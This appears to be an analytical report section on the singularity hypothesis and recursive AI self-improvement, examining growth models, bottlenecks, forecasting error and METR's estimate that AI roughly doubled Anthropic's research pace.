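|---|---|---|---|
| Overall speed-up if the rest runs 10 times faster | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| Overall speed-up if the rest runs 1,000 times faster | 2.0 | 9.9 | 91 |
| Highest possible speed-up | 2 | 10 | 100 |

Thorstad goes further in his summary and says that a single bottleneck could halt an intelligence explosion. The arithmetic shows only that a bottleneck would limit the speed. Research running ten times faster than before would still complete a decade of work in a year, and people may find ways around the bottleneck in the meantime.

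Bottlenecks would also make forecasting easier. In the 10% column, a forecaster who misjudges AI's working speed by a factor of 100 misjudges the pace of research by less than a factor of two. The forecaster mainly needs to know what share of the work stays at the old speed.

One reply is that AI could avoid the slowest steps. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* argues that better training methods and network designs could make AI much more capable on existing hardware, so progress wouldn't have to wait for new factories. But software research has its own bottlenecks. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider evaluation one of the most plausible. An AI system that proposes a thousand changes to its successor needs a way to tell which are improvements, and nobody yet has a method of checking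 that scales up as quickly as the proposals could.

Thorstad also points to physical limits, again using chips as his example. Transistors are now about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more densely produces too much heat, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Most of the experts he cites think Moore's law has ended or will end this decade.

Such limits guarantee that growth will eventually stop, but it could stop just above human ability or a million times beyond it. Better chips are only part of recent progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, investment in computing 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold, which multiply to about 11-fold a year. If chips stopped improving, the other two would still give 7.5-fold, although investment can't keep growing at that rate for long either.

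### Chess ratings and the measurement of intelligence

Thorstad's remaining objection is that ability rises much more slowly than computing power. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022), who studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and modelling underground oil reservoirs. In each case, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. He also notes that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which few people would accept.

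But whether progress in chess looks linear depends on the unit. Thompson's team used Elo ratings, and a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Under the Elo formula, every 400 points multiplies those odds by ten, counting a draw as half a win. If each doubling of computing power adds 50 points, then after ten doublings the program is 500 points stronger, and its odds against the original version are about 18 to 1. After twenty doublings they are about 316 to 1.

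In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) argued against believers in the singularity that exponential growth in intelligence is merely linear on a logarithmic scale. This point counts equally against Thorstad, because Elo is a logarithmic scale.

Part of the objection still holds after the change of units. Twenty doublings multiply computing power by about a million, but the odds in the example rise only 316-fold. For the odds to grow as fast as computing power, each doubling would have to add about 120 Elo points. Thorstad can therefore still claim that ability grows more slowly than computing power, but not that it grows linearly on every reasonable measure.

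The choice of unit is a problem for Chalmers too. He claims that a gain in intelligence brings a "proportionate" gain in design ability, but there is no agreed scale for checking this. A 10% gain in Elo points, for example, isn't a fixed amount of skill, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Thorstad is right to ask people who talk about a thousandfold increase in intelligence what quantity they mean.

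For self-improvement, the useful measure is how much a better system speeds up research, and test scores can be a poor guide to that. A system can improve steadily for years while remaining useless for a task, then become useful within a few months. Genewein and colleagues list some recent results from AI systems, including a proof that the equations of fluid flow, with an outside force added, can produce infinite values in finite time. A program that gets most of the way to such a proof is much less useful to mathematicians than one that finishes it.

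### One comparison with Alan Turing

Chalmers's direct evidence for the proportionality thesis is a comparison between Alan Turing and an average human. He thought a fairly small difference in design ability had produced a large difference in results, since Turing designed a computer and the average human designed nothing important.

Thorstad objects that Turing's case, at one moment, can't show that the pattern will hold through a long series of improvements. The case is also favourable, because Turing worked at the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. And the comparison conflates intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad says that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they couldn't have done his work. Turing's achievements might equally show that his design ability was far above average.

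These criticisms seem right, and they leave the thesis with very little support, but they don't show that it is false. Chalmers said that the proportional relationship *always* holds, when he only needed it to hold, or nearly hold, from AI+ to AI++.

### The weak and strong hypotheses

Philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Forethought researcher Tom Davidson answered the recent critics in *Rebooting the singularity*. Announcing the paper, Kirk-Giannini (2025) wrote that there are more good arguments for the hypothesis, and fewer against it, than many philosophers assume.

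Their broad hypothesis is that a period of rapid technological progress will begin once AI systems can contribute to AI research. They divide it into a weak and a strong version, and argue that the weak version has a considerably more forceful case, faces much less compelling objections, and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version, using data on progress in machine learning and a new mathematical model.

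*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk, makes a similarly modest claim. It calls the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable, but calls it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety. Such a change would not require infinite growth or an intelligence gap like the one between humans and mice.

Thorstad's objections are much weaker against this smaller claim, some more than others. The claim carries a lighter burden of proof, and physical limits hardly matter unless they are very close. Thorstad himself says that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge." He expects them to slow progress over many cycles of improvement.

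Bottlenecks are a more serious objection, because they could prevent even a short burst. If half of AI research can't speed up, the whole can never go more than twice as fast, however good the AI is. It also matters that ability rises slowly with computing power, because each round of progress might produce only slightly better researchers.

However, more computing power can also run more automated researchers. Forethought expects that soon after AI can fully automate AI research, there could be far more of them than there are human researchers today. A critic of *Rebooting the singularity* doubted that this would help much, because copies of one system all have the same ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini replied with a thought experiment about Ava, a talented researcher at a top AI company. A company that keeps hiring engineers has to settle for worse ones, but if it could duplicate Ava,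 each copy would be as talented as she is. The copies could also work on different problems and learn different things.

The critic accepted that a few Avas would be useful, but thought a company made up entirely of them would be a "literal groupthink factory", with the same blind spots everywhere. This worry seems fair for fields that advance through disagreement. It is weaker for work the copies can test, such as making a program run faster, because they would notice when an idea failed.

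A short burst of rapid progress could be nearly as worrying as a long one because safety work takes time. Suppose researchers need a year to find out whether a new kind of system is safe, and progress that used to take five years now takes six months. The systems they are studying will be out of date before they finish, even if progress slows again the following year.

Thorstad questions how dangerous AI would be without extreme growth. The best-known argument that AI could destroy humanity, which he attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, depends on one system becoming overwhelmingly powerful before anyone can respond. Slower growth would give rival projects time to catch up and people time to react. Anyone who still expects a catastrophe must explain how a less powerful system could cause one. This is a reasonable demand, but a burst of progress could be dangerous without producing a system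 capable of causing human extinction.

### From fast growth to failed forecasts

Good does not mention prediction in any of his steps, nor does Chalmers in his premises. Chalmers used "singularity" only for an intelligence explosion driven by machines designing better machines. He set aside a looser sense, which includes unpredictable consequences, and a strict sense, which requires infinity. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his later response to 26 commentaries, he again defined a singularity as a rapid increase to superintelligence, without reference to what anyone could foresee.

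Other writers include unpredictability in the definition of the singularity. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as the point after which AI's development is out of human control and hard to predict. Proving that a singularity in this sense will happen would also prove that AI's development will become hard to predict, but only because of how the term is defined.

Anyone who knows the rule behind accelerating growth can still predict it, and Bostrom's example even gives a date for reaching infinity. The conclusion that forecasts will fail needs another premise, most plausibly that forecasters can't measure the inputs accurately enough.

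Bostrom's example shows how much this could matter. It assumes that intelligence was doubling every 18 months before AI began contributing. If the true doubling time was 24 months, intelligence becomes infinite at month 24 instead of month 18. Just before month 18, when the forecast shows a thousandfold increase, the real increase is only about fivefold. Genewein and colleagues warn that under exponential or hyperbolic growth, "uncertainty margins rapidly explode", and that the average forecast may then be of little use for decisions.

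Under the strong hypothesis, this kind of error can keep growing for as long as the acceleration lasts, but after a short burst it stops growing. Suppose AI research runs ten times faster for one year and then returns to its old pace. A forecaster who didn't expect the burst ends the year nine years of progress behind and stays that far behind. One who expected a fivefold burst is off by five years of progress. Errors of that size at a lead time of one year would count as substantive unpredictability, since feedback caused them, but only forecasts around the time of the burst would be bad. Afterwards, forecasters could go back to extending the trend from a new starting point.

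Even if Thorstad's doubts about growth are right, AI progress could still be hard to forecast. If progress slows because ideas run out or experiments take too long, AI's abilities will follow an S-curve, and forecasters will want to know when the slowdown begins. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to slow growth well before any singularity, but say that nobody knows when this will happen for automated AI research. A forecaster who expects the slowdown in 2028 and one who expects it in 2035 could both agree with everything Thorstad wrote and still make very different forecasts for 2032.

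Outsiders may also lack the data to make a forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a possible takeoff in which AI improves quickly inside companies but spreads slowly through the economy, so outside observers see little of the progress until companies release their systems. A company's own staff might then forecast its progress quite well while everyone else was badly wrong. Publishing the company's internal measurements would improve public forecasts without slowing the takeoff.

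## When feedback makes growth explosive, and how fast forecast error grows

Many recent models of self-improving AI come down to one equation. If A is AI's capability at research and t is time, then

dA/dt = k × A^r

The left side is the speed at which capability grows. The constant k sets the starting speed, and the returns exponent r sets how strong the feedback is. Each time capability doubles, it grows 2^r times as fast.

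With r at 0 there is no feedback, and capability rises in a straight line. With r at ½, it grows roughly with the square of time. At exactly 1 growth is exponential, and for any r above 1 it is hyperbolic. If capability starts at 1, the solution for any r except 1 is

A = [1 + (1 − r)kt]^(1/(1 − r))

When r is above 1, the bracket shrinks as time passes and reaches zero at t = 1/((r − 1)k). The bracket's exponent is negative, so A becomes infinite at that time.

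Several older curves are versions of this equation. The 1960 population formula and Bostrom's example in which intelligence gets easier to improve both have an r of about 2. Roodman's model of the world economy, without its shocks and its constant term, has an r of 1.55.

### Where the exponent comes from

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model of research in which

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

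Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive they are. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.52 if λ is 0.6, because some researchers repeat others' work. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, each time technology doubles, the growth rate that the same number of researchers can achieve falls by 29%.

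With a fixed number of people, percentage growth in this model always slows down. But if AI does the research, the number of researchers isn't fixed. It equals the amount of computing power, C, multiplied by how much research each unit of computing power can do. Recent models take A to be that efficiency, so L = C × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

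If computing power stays the same, everything before the last term is constant, and r = 1 + λ − β.

Each doubling of A now doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 1.52 in the example. It also uses up the easier ideas, which multiplies the growth rate by 0.71. Together, these effects raise the growth rate by 7% with every doubling, and r is 1.1.

The philosopher Toby Ord goes through this derivation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He points out that A measures efficiency, not intelligence, so strictly speaking the model describes an explosion in the amount of labour. He thinks the model may still be useful as a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

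Many papers use the letter r for a different number, λ/β, which is better called the returns ratio. It is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The ratio is above 1 exactly when the exponent is above 1, but the two usually differ, because the exponent equals 1 + β × (ratio − 1). A ratio of 1.2 means an exponent of 1.1 if β is 0.5, and 1.2 if β is 1. Nearly all published estimates are of the ratio, which researchers can work out from growth rates alone.

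### What the record of AI software suggests

Researchers estimate the ratio by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that the useful work AI does with a given amount of computing has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of research staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first number by the logarithm of the second gives a ratio of 1.07. Each doubling of research effort has therefore made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to sustain the next round.

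Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates by Erdil and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden, and Ho and Whitfill:

| Estimate | Software | Central ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

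Only the last range lies entirely above 1. Tadepalli's own range is 0.45 to 2.52. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes more confidently that software is probably improving faster than research effort is growing. It adds that the first systems able to fully automate AI development might produce dramatically better ones within months, on the same computers.

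In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) apply Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of the ratio, between 1.2 and 1.9, to a case where AI can do all the research. If the ratio stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

These models assume that many weak researchers can substitute for one good one. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, an explosion requires AI to become more efficient and to take over new kinds of research task, both fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks still done by humans limit the pace of research. If AI takes over new tasks without becoming more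 efficient, the same computing power has to cover more work, and the automated workforce doesn't grow.

The second condition looks easier to meet. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, automates about 60% of the research work still left to humans. The resulting ratio is 3.45, though its range, 0.60 to 8.22, also includes 1.

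Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs, and 49% of them led to an explosion. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The draws are more useful for showing that forecasters most need to measure how fast efficiency grows. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth exploded, while 85% of the fastest fifth did. Learning that growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

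### Whether the loop needs more chips

AI companies need computers both to run automated researchers and to test researchers' ideas. If a company suddenly had a hundred times as many researchers but the same number of chips, many of the researchers might spend their time waiting for experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to try to measure how easily extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power. They got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so a software explosion could go ahead on existing chips. Their other model allows for experiments that grow along with the largest AI systems, and there researchers can hardly replace computing power at all, so adding research effort without adding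 chips achieves little.

The disagreement is therefore about how large an experiment has to be. If researchers must test an idea at a hundredth of the size of the largest model before they trust it, tests get more expensive as fast as the models grow. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and might get better at it. But researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at the largest scale, and Chan and colleagues say nobody has the data to settle the question.

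The estimate of 1.07 assumes that all the progress came from research staff, and a rough calculation shows how much that assumption matters. If staff and computing power for experiments are equally important, and that computing power grew fourfold a year, about as fast as it did for the largest training runs, the ratio falls to about 0.8. This is because total research inputs then grew faster than staff alone. In a software explosion the chips stay fixed, so better AI can add to research labor but not to computing power, which halves the ratio to about 0.4. Under these assumptions, the same record of progress implies that the feedback loop dies out.

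AI could also help supply more chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops would sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The two chip loops are more likely to work than the software loop, but they are slower because new chips need factories.

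*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* combines several feedback loops in one model. Progress in one research field helps others, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh diminishing returns, so a software loop too weak to cause an explosion alone can still contribute to one. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

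### Dividing the work among millions

The estimates also assume that λ stays the same however many researchers there are, but they come from a period when AI companies employed at most thousands. Chan and colleagues calculate that one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI matches them at today's running costs.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) doubts that λ would keep its value after such an increase. He gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, often several times over. Jones's equation, by contrast, allows progress at any speed if there are enough researchers.

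In Trammell's model, the number of researchers who can usefully work at once depends on tools for dividing and combining their work, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If these tools improve as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual result holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology itself improves, growth still explodes, but more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

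AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since a new copy can start with everything its colleagues know. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. He shares the worry about groupthink among copies, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Hardly anyone has measured how fast the limit on the number of useful researchers rises, so past growth rates alone can't show whether an explosion will happen.

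### Small errors in the exponent

Suppose capability starts at 1 and is growing at a rate that would double it in a year. The forecaster knows this rate exactly but isn't sure whether r is 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1, a much narrower range than the published estimates suggest.

| Years from the start | r = 0.9 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.1 | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 2.00 | 2.05 | 1.05 |
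| 3 | 6.6 | 8 | 10.3 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 20 | 32 | 70 | 3.6 |
| 10 | about 190 | 1,024 | about 135,000 | about 700 |
| 14 | about 880 | 16,384 | about 2 quadrillion | about 2 trillion |

With r = 1.1, capability reaches infinity after 14.4 years. The three forecasts are within about 5% of each other after one year, but after ten years the highest is about 700 times the lowest.

The forecast fails because r is uncertain. A forecaster who knew that r was exactly 1.1 could calculate every figure in that column, even though growth accelerates.

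But the same uncertainty about r affects forecasts much less when feedback is weak. If r is between 0.4 and 0.6, a range as wide as before, the forecasts for year ten run from about 15 to 28, less than a factor of two apart. Growth slows so much that it amplifies the error only a little.

The error also grows differently from the error in an ordinary trend. When forecasters misjudge the yearly fall in solar prices, the resulting error in the logarithm of the price grows in proportion to the lead time. For r close to 1, the logarithm of capability is roughly

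ln A ≈ kt + (r − 1)(kt)²/2

so an error in r produces an error that grows with the square of the lead time at first, and faster than that later.

Growth is substantively unpredictable only if forecasts made a fixed time ahead get worse as time passes. Suppose r is 1.1, and a forecaster always knows the current capability and growth rate but knows only that r is between 0.9 and 1.1. At the start, the highest forecast for one year ahead is 5% above the lowest. By year ten, the highest is 1.7 times the lowest, and by year 13 it is about 860 times the lowest. If r is 0.9, one-year forecasts improve, and by year ten the range has narrowed to less than 2%.

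A real forecaster would slowly learn something about r. In the example, the first doubling takes 11.6 months if r is 1.1 and 12.4 months if r is 0.9. If AI progress were as noisy as solar prices, the accumulated noise after three years would be about as large as the gap between r = 1.0 and r = 1.1. r may also change if ideas run out or automated researchers start getting in each other's way.

Ord also points out that whether growth reaches infinity depends on how feedback behaves at every future level of capability, while measurements cover only the levels reached so far. For example, if monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising by ten percentage points a month, growth would accelerate forever without reaching infinity at any date, though many people would suspect a hyperbola from the first three figures.

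### How short a generation can get

The growth equation also assumes that improvements feed back instantly. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test the next system before it can help with research. The time this takes is the generation time.

In Solomonoff's speed explosion, which Chalmers borrowed, speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after another half a year, and so on, so speed is infinite at year four.

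Suppose that no generation can take less than three months, which is about how long Chan and colleagues say a large training run can take today. The first five doublings then finish at years 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and 4. The gain by year 4 is 32-fold, whereas in the original model it was infinite.

| Shortest possible generation | Gain by year 4 | Gain by year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 16-fold | 64-fold |
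| Three months | 32-fold | 512-fold |
| One month | 64-fold | about 260,000-fold |
| No minimum | infinite | – |

If generations can't get shorter than some minimum, growth never becomes infinite, but the forecaster has to know that minimum. A wrong value changes the forecast only modestly at year four but enormously at year five. Once generations reach the minimum, however, the doubling time is constant again, and forecasters can measure it and extend the trend.

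Ord proves a general version of this result. In a loop made of separate steps, capability reaches infinity at a finite date only if both the generation times add up to a finite total and capability would grow without limit if the loop ran forever.

Suppose the generations take 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. Their total length is infinite, so only finitely many fit before any date, and capability is finite at every date even if each generation multiplies it by an astronomical number. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, all of them together take about 101 years. Capability reaches infinity by then even if the nth generation adds just 1/n to it.

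Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops, such as an AI rewriting the software that manages its own work, take seconds but improve only a small part of the system and would soon run out of gains. Others, such as developing a new way to make chips, can take decades. He thinks it plausible that growth would start at a steady human pace, accelerate as AI shortened the generations, settle at a much faster steady pace and finally level off. On this path, forecasts based on past trends would be worst during the acceleration and near the final slowdown.

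Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar limit with a model borrowed from the study of stability. As with a disease, if the reproduction number is above 1, a small improvement in AI leads to larger improvements in later generations, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a generation time of six months, the effect can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, however many researchers take part.

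Burtsev also shows that rapid progress is poor evidence of a self-sustaining loop. A company can progress quickly by spending more while its reproduction number stays below 1, and a company's number can pass 1 some time before anyone sees progress accelerate. Because improvements spread between companies, the industry's reproduction number can be above 1 even when every company's is below 1. Forecasters who studied each company separately would miss this.

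### Frictions and average forecasts

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein and colleagues) lists seven things that could slow AI's progress beyond human level. Developers could run out of good training data, or the demand for money, energy and chips could outgrow the supply. Today's neural networks might be the wrong kind of system. Research might keep getting harder. AI trained mostly on human concepts might be bad at forming new ones. Researchers might not find a fast enough way to evaluate superhuman systems. And people might slow AI down deliberately after an accident or public backlash.

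They give possible remedies for each friction. For instance, AI can generate some of its own training data, and competition between countries could override a deliberate slowdown. If research gets harder, they point out that a company with automated researchers might run 20 times as many within hours by taking computers off other work. That is a larger increase in researchers than the chip industry needed over four decades. They leave open whether each friction would stop progress or only slow it.

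Forecasts depend on which part of the growth equation a friction changes. In the example with r = 1.1, halving k delays the infinity from 14.4 years to 28.9, while lowering r by 0.1 removes it. A shortage of money might lower k and harder research might lower r, but in the early years both would look like slightly slower progress.

Genewein and colleagues write that "uncertainty margins rapidly explode" under both exponential and hyperbolic growth, but the margins widen much faster under hyperbolic growth. Suppose r is known but the starting growth rate could be 10% higher or lower than expected. After ten years, the highest forecast is four times the lowest under exponential growth, and about 100 times the lowest under hyperbolic growth with r = 1.1.

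The worked example also supports their warning about average forecasts. If r is equally likely to be 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1, the average forecast for year ten is about 45,000, which is far from all three possible outcomes. At 14.4 years the average is infinite, although the forecasts for r = 0.9 and r = 1.0 are only about 1,000 and 22,000.

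## Measurements of how much AI now speeds up AI research

Forecasters could narrow these ranges by measuring the feedback directly. To do this, they need the research speed-up, which is the pace of AI progress divided by what the pace would be without AI's help. Nobody can observe a leading AI company working without AI any more, so every published estimate depends partly on judgement.

The most thorough attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people work on the assessment for eleven weeks, ending on 29 October. It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and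 studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR's staff saw the scores of unreleased Anthropic models but didn't test those models themselves.

### What METR measured

The public part of METR's case depends mainly on one number, the AECI. This is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI makes by combining the results of many benchmarks into a single score.

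METR found that the AECI has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic gains roughly as much on the index in one year as it used to in two.

METR's timeline includes models that Anthropic never released, dated by when most employees could use them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that these internal models raised an earlier estimate of 1.7 to 1.9 and rule out the possibility that Anthropic made a single jump with its Claude Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace. The public models alone had left that possibility open.

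The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score, but not the choice of models or the way the index turns test results into points. The size of a gain on the index depends on an assumption about how hard the tasks are. When METR varied its assumption about the spread of difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Brinsa, most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

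The estimate also drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later climb look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which makes its later pace look faster by comparison.

### What METR judged

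METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most, but not all, of the team agreed. METR added that it would not be surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3. This range expresses the team's uncertainty after reviewing benchmark results, interviews and a good deal of non-public evidence. It was not calculated, although Mowshowitz calls it a confidence interval.

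The low end is plausible because several of the alternative fits give figures well below 1.9 and the baseline may have been unusually slow. The high end is plausible because the main fit's interval already reaches 2.8 and Anthropic may be closer to automating its research than METR thinks.

METR estimated that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, "perhaps" 80%, but called this subjective estimate substantially uncertain. It thought that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. It ruled out training compute as a cause because it was confident that compute hadn't grown faster than before. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more ideas, while another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

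| Figure | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the AECI since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | Fit to benchmark scores |
| The same, with other assumptions about difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Fits to benchmark scores |
| The same, with all developers' models | 1.4 times | Fit to benchmark scores |
| Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks | About 2 times (1.3 to 3 unsurprising) | Judgement of most of the team |
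| Share of the acceleration due to AI | About 80% | Subjective estimate |

If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, the research speed-up is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Even if the 80% were exactly right, METR's range for the pace implies a speed-up of anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4.

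Outsiders can't check how METR reached the 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says the redacted material included METR's reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

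Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities work, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed that one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at doubled progress, if AI is plausibly the cause. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2. METR used figures from it to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, but the estimate depends too much on the choice of scale to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's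 Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

### Twelve times faster at a desk

Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

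METR has good reason to distrust such reports. In its early 2025 experiment on open-source programmers, AI made tasks take 19% longer (METR, 2026). In a later study, AI cut task time by about 18% for returning programmers and 4% for new recruits, but the confidence intervals for both estimates include zero. The true gains may be larger, because many of the people and tasks that benefit most from AI dropped out of the sample. In a survey published in May 2026, respondents gave a median estimate that AI made them three times as fast, but they put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times (METR, 2026).

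METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report. METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

But Cotra explains how a twelvefold gain for individuals and a doubled pace for the company could both be right. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the software uses that power. If each normally contributes half of the progress and only software speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, because ½ + 3 × ½ = 2. Better software needs both researchers and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, and the computing power grows no faster than before, researchers have to get nine (3²) times as much done.

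| Overall pace of progress | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of software progress needed | 1.6 | 1.8 | 3 | 5 |
| Gain in researchers' output needed | 2.6 | 3.2 | 9 | 25 |

The table applies this reasoning to several of METR's figures, assuming that AI caused all the acceleration. Cotra allows for software contributing more than half, which lowers the required gain to between four and nine. Cotra then raises it to about ten because faster progress has already used up some of the easier ideas.

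This is close to the 12 in the Slack polls, but the agreement isn't strong evidence because it depends on the guess that researchers and experiments matter equally. If experiments counted for two-thirds, researchers would need to get 27 times as much done to triple the pace of software progress. And if the real acceleration is 1.4, the required gain is close to the threefold speedup in METR's survey.

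### Why one reading can't show runaway growth

Even if the research speed-up is exactly 1.7, that doesn't show that AI progress is feeding on itself strongly enough to keep accelerating, because progress can settle at a higher speed.

This seems to have happened once already. Epoch AI found that its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, nearly as large a change as METR found at Anthropic. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. These new methods explain the acceleration well enough without automated researchers. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so the later doubling is in addition to this acceleration.

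In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd lists explanations for an unusually good result from Claude Mythos that also apply to METR's figures. The result could be a fluke. Anthropic could be catching up after falling behind, or it could have increased its training compute by an amount it can't keep repeating. AI could be learning general skills that improve its scores on many tests at once, or it could be speeding up the research. METR's data are evidence against a fluke and extra compute, but weaker evidence against catching up, given the figure of 1.4 for all developers. General skills are the hardest to rule out from benchmark scores, because they would make the scores accelerate even if humans did all the research.

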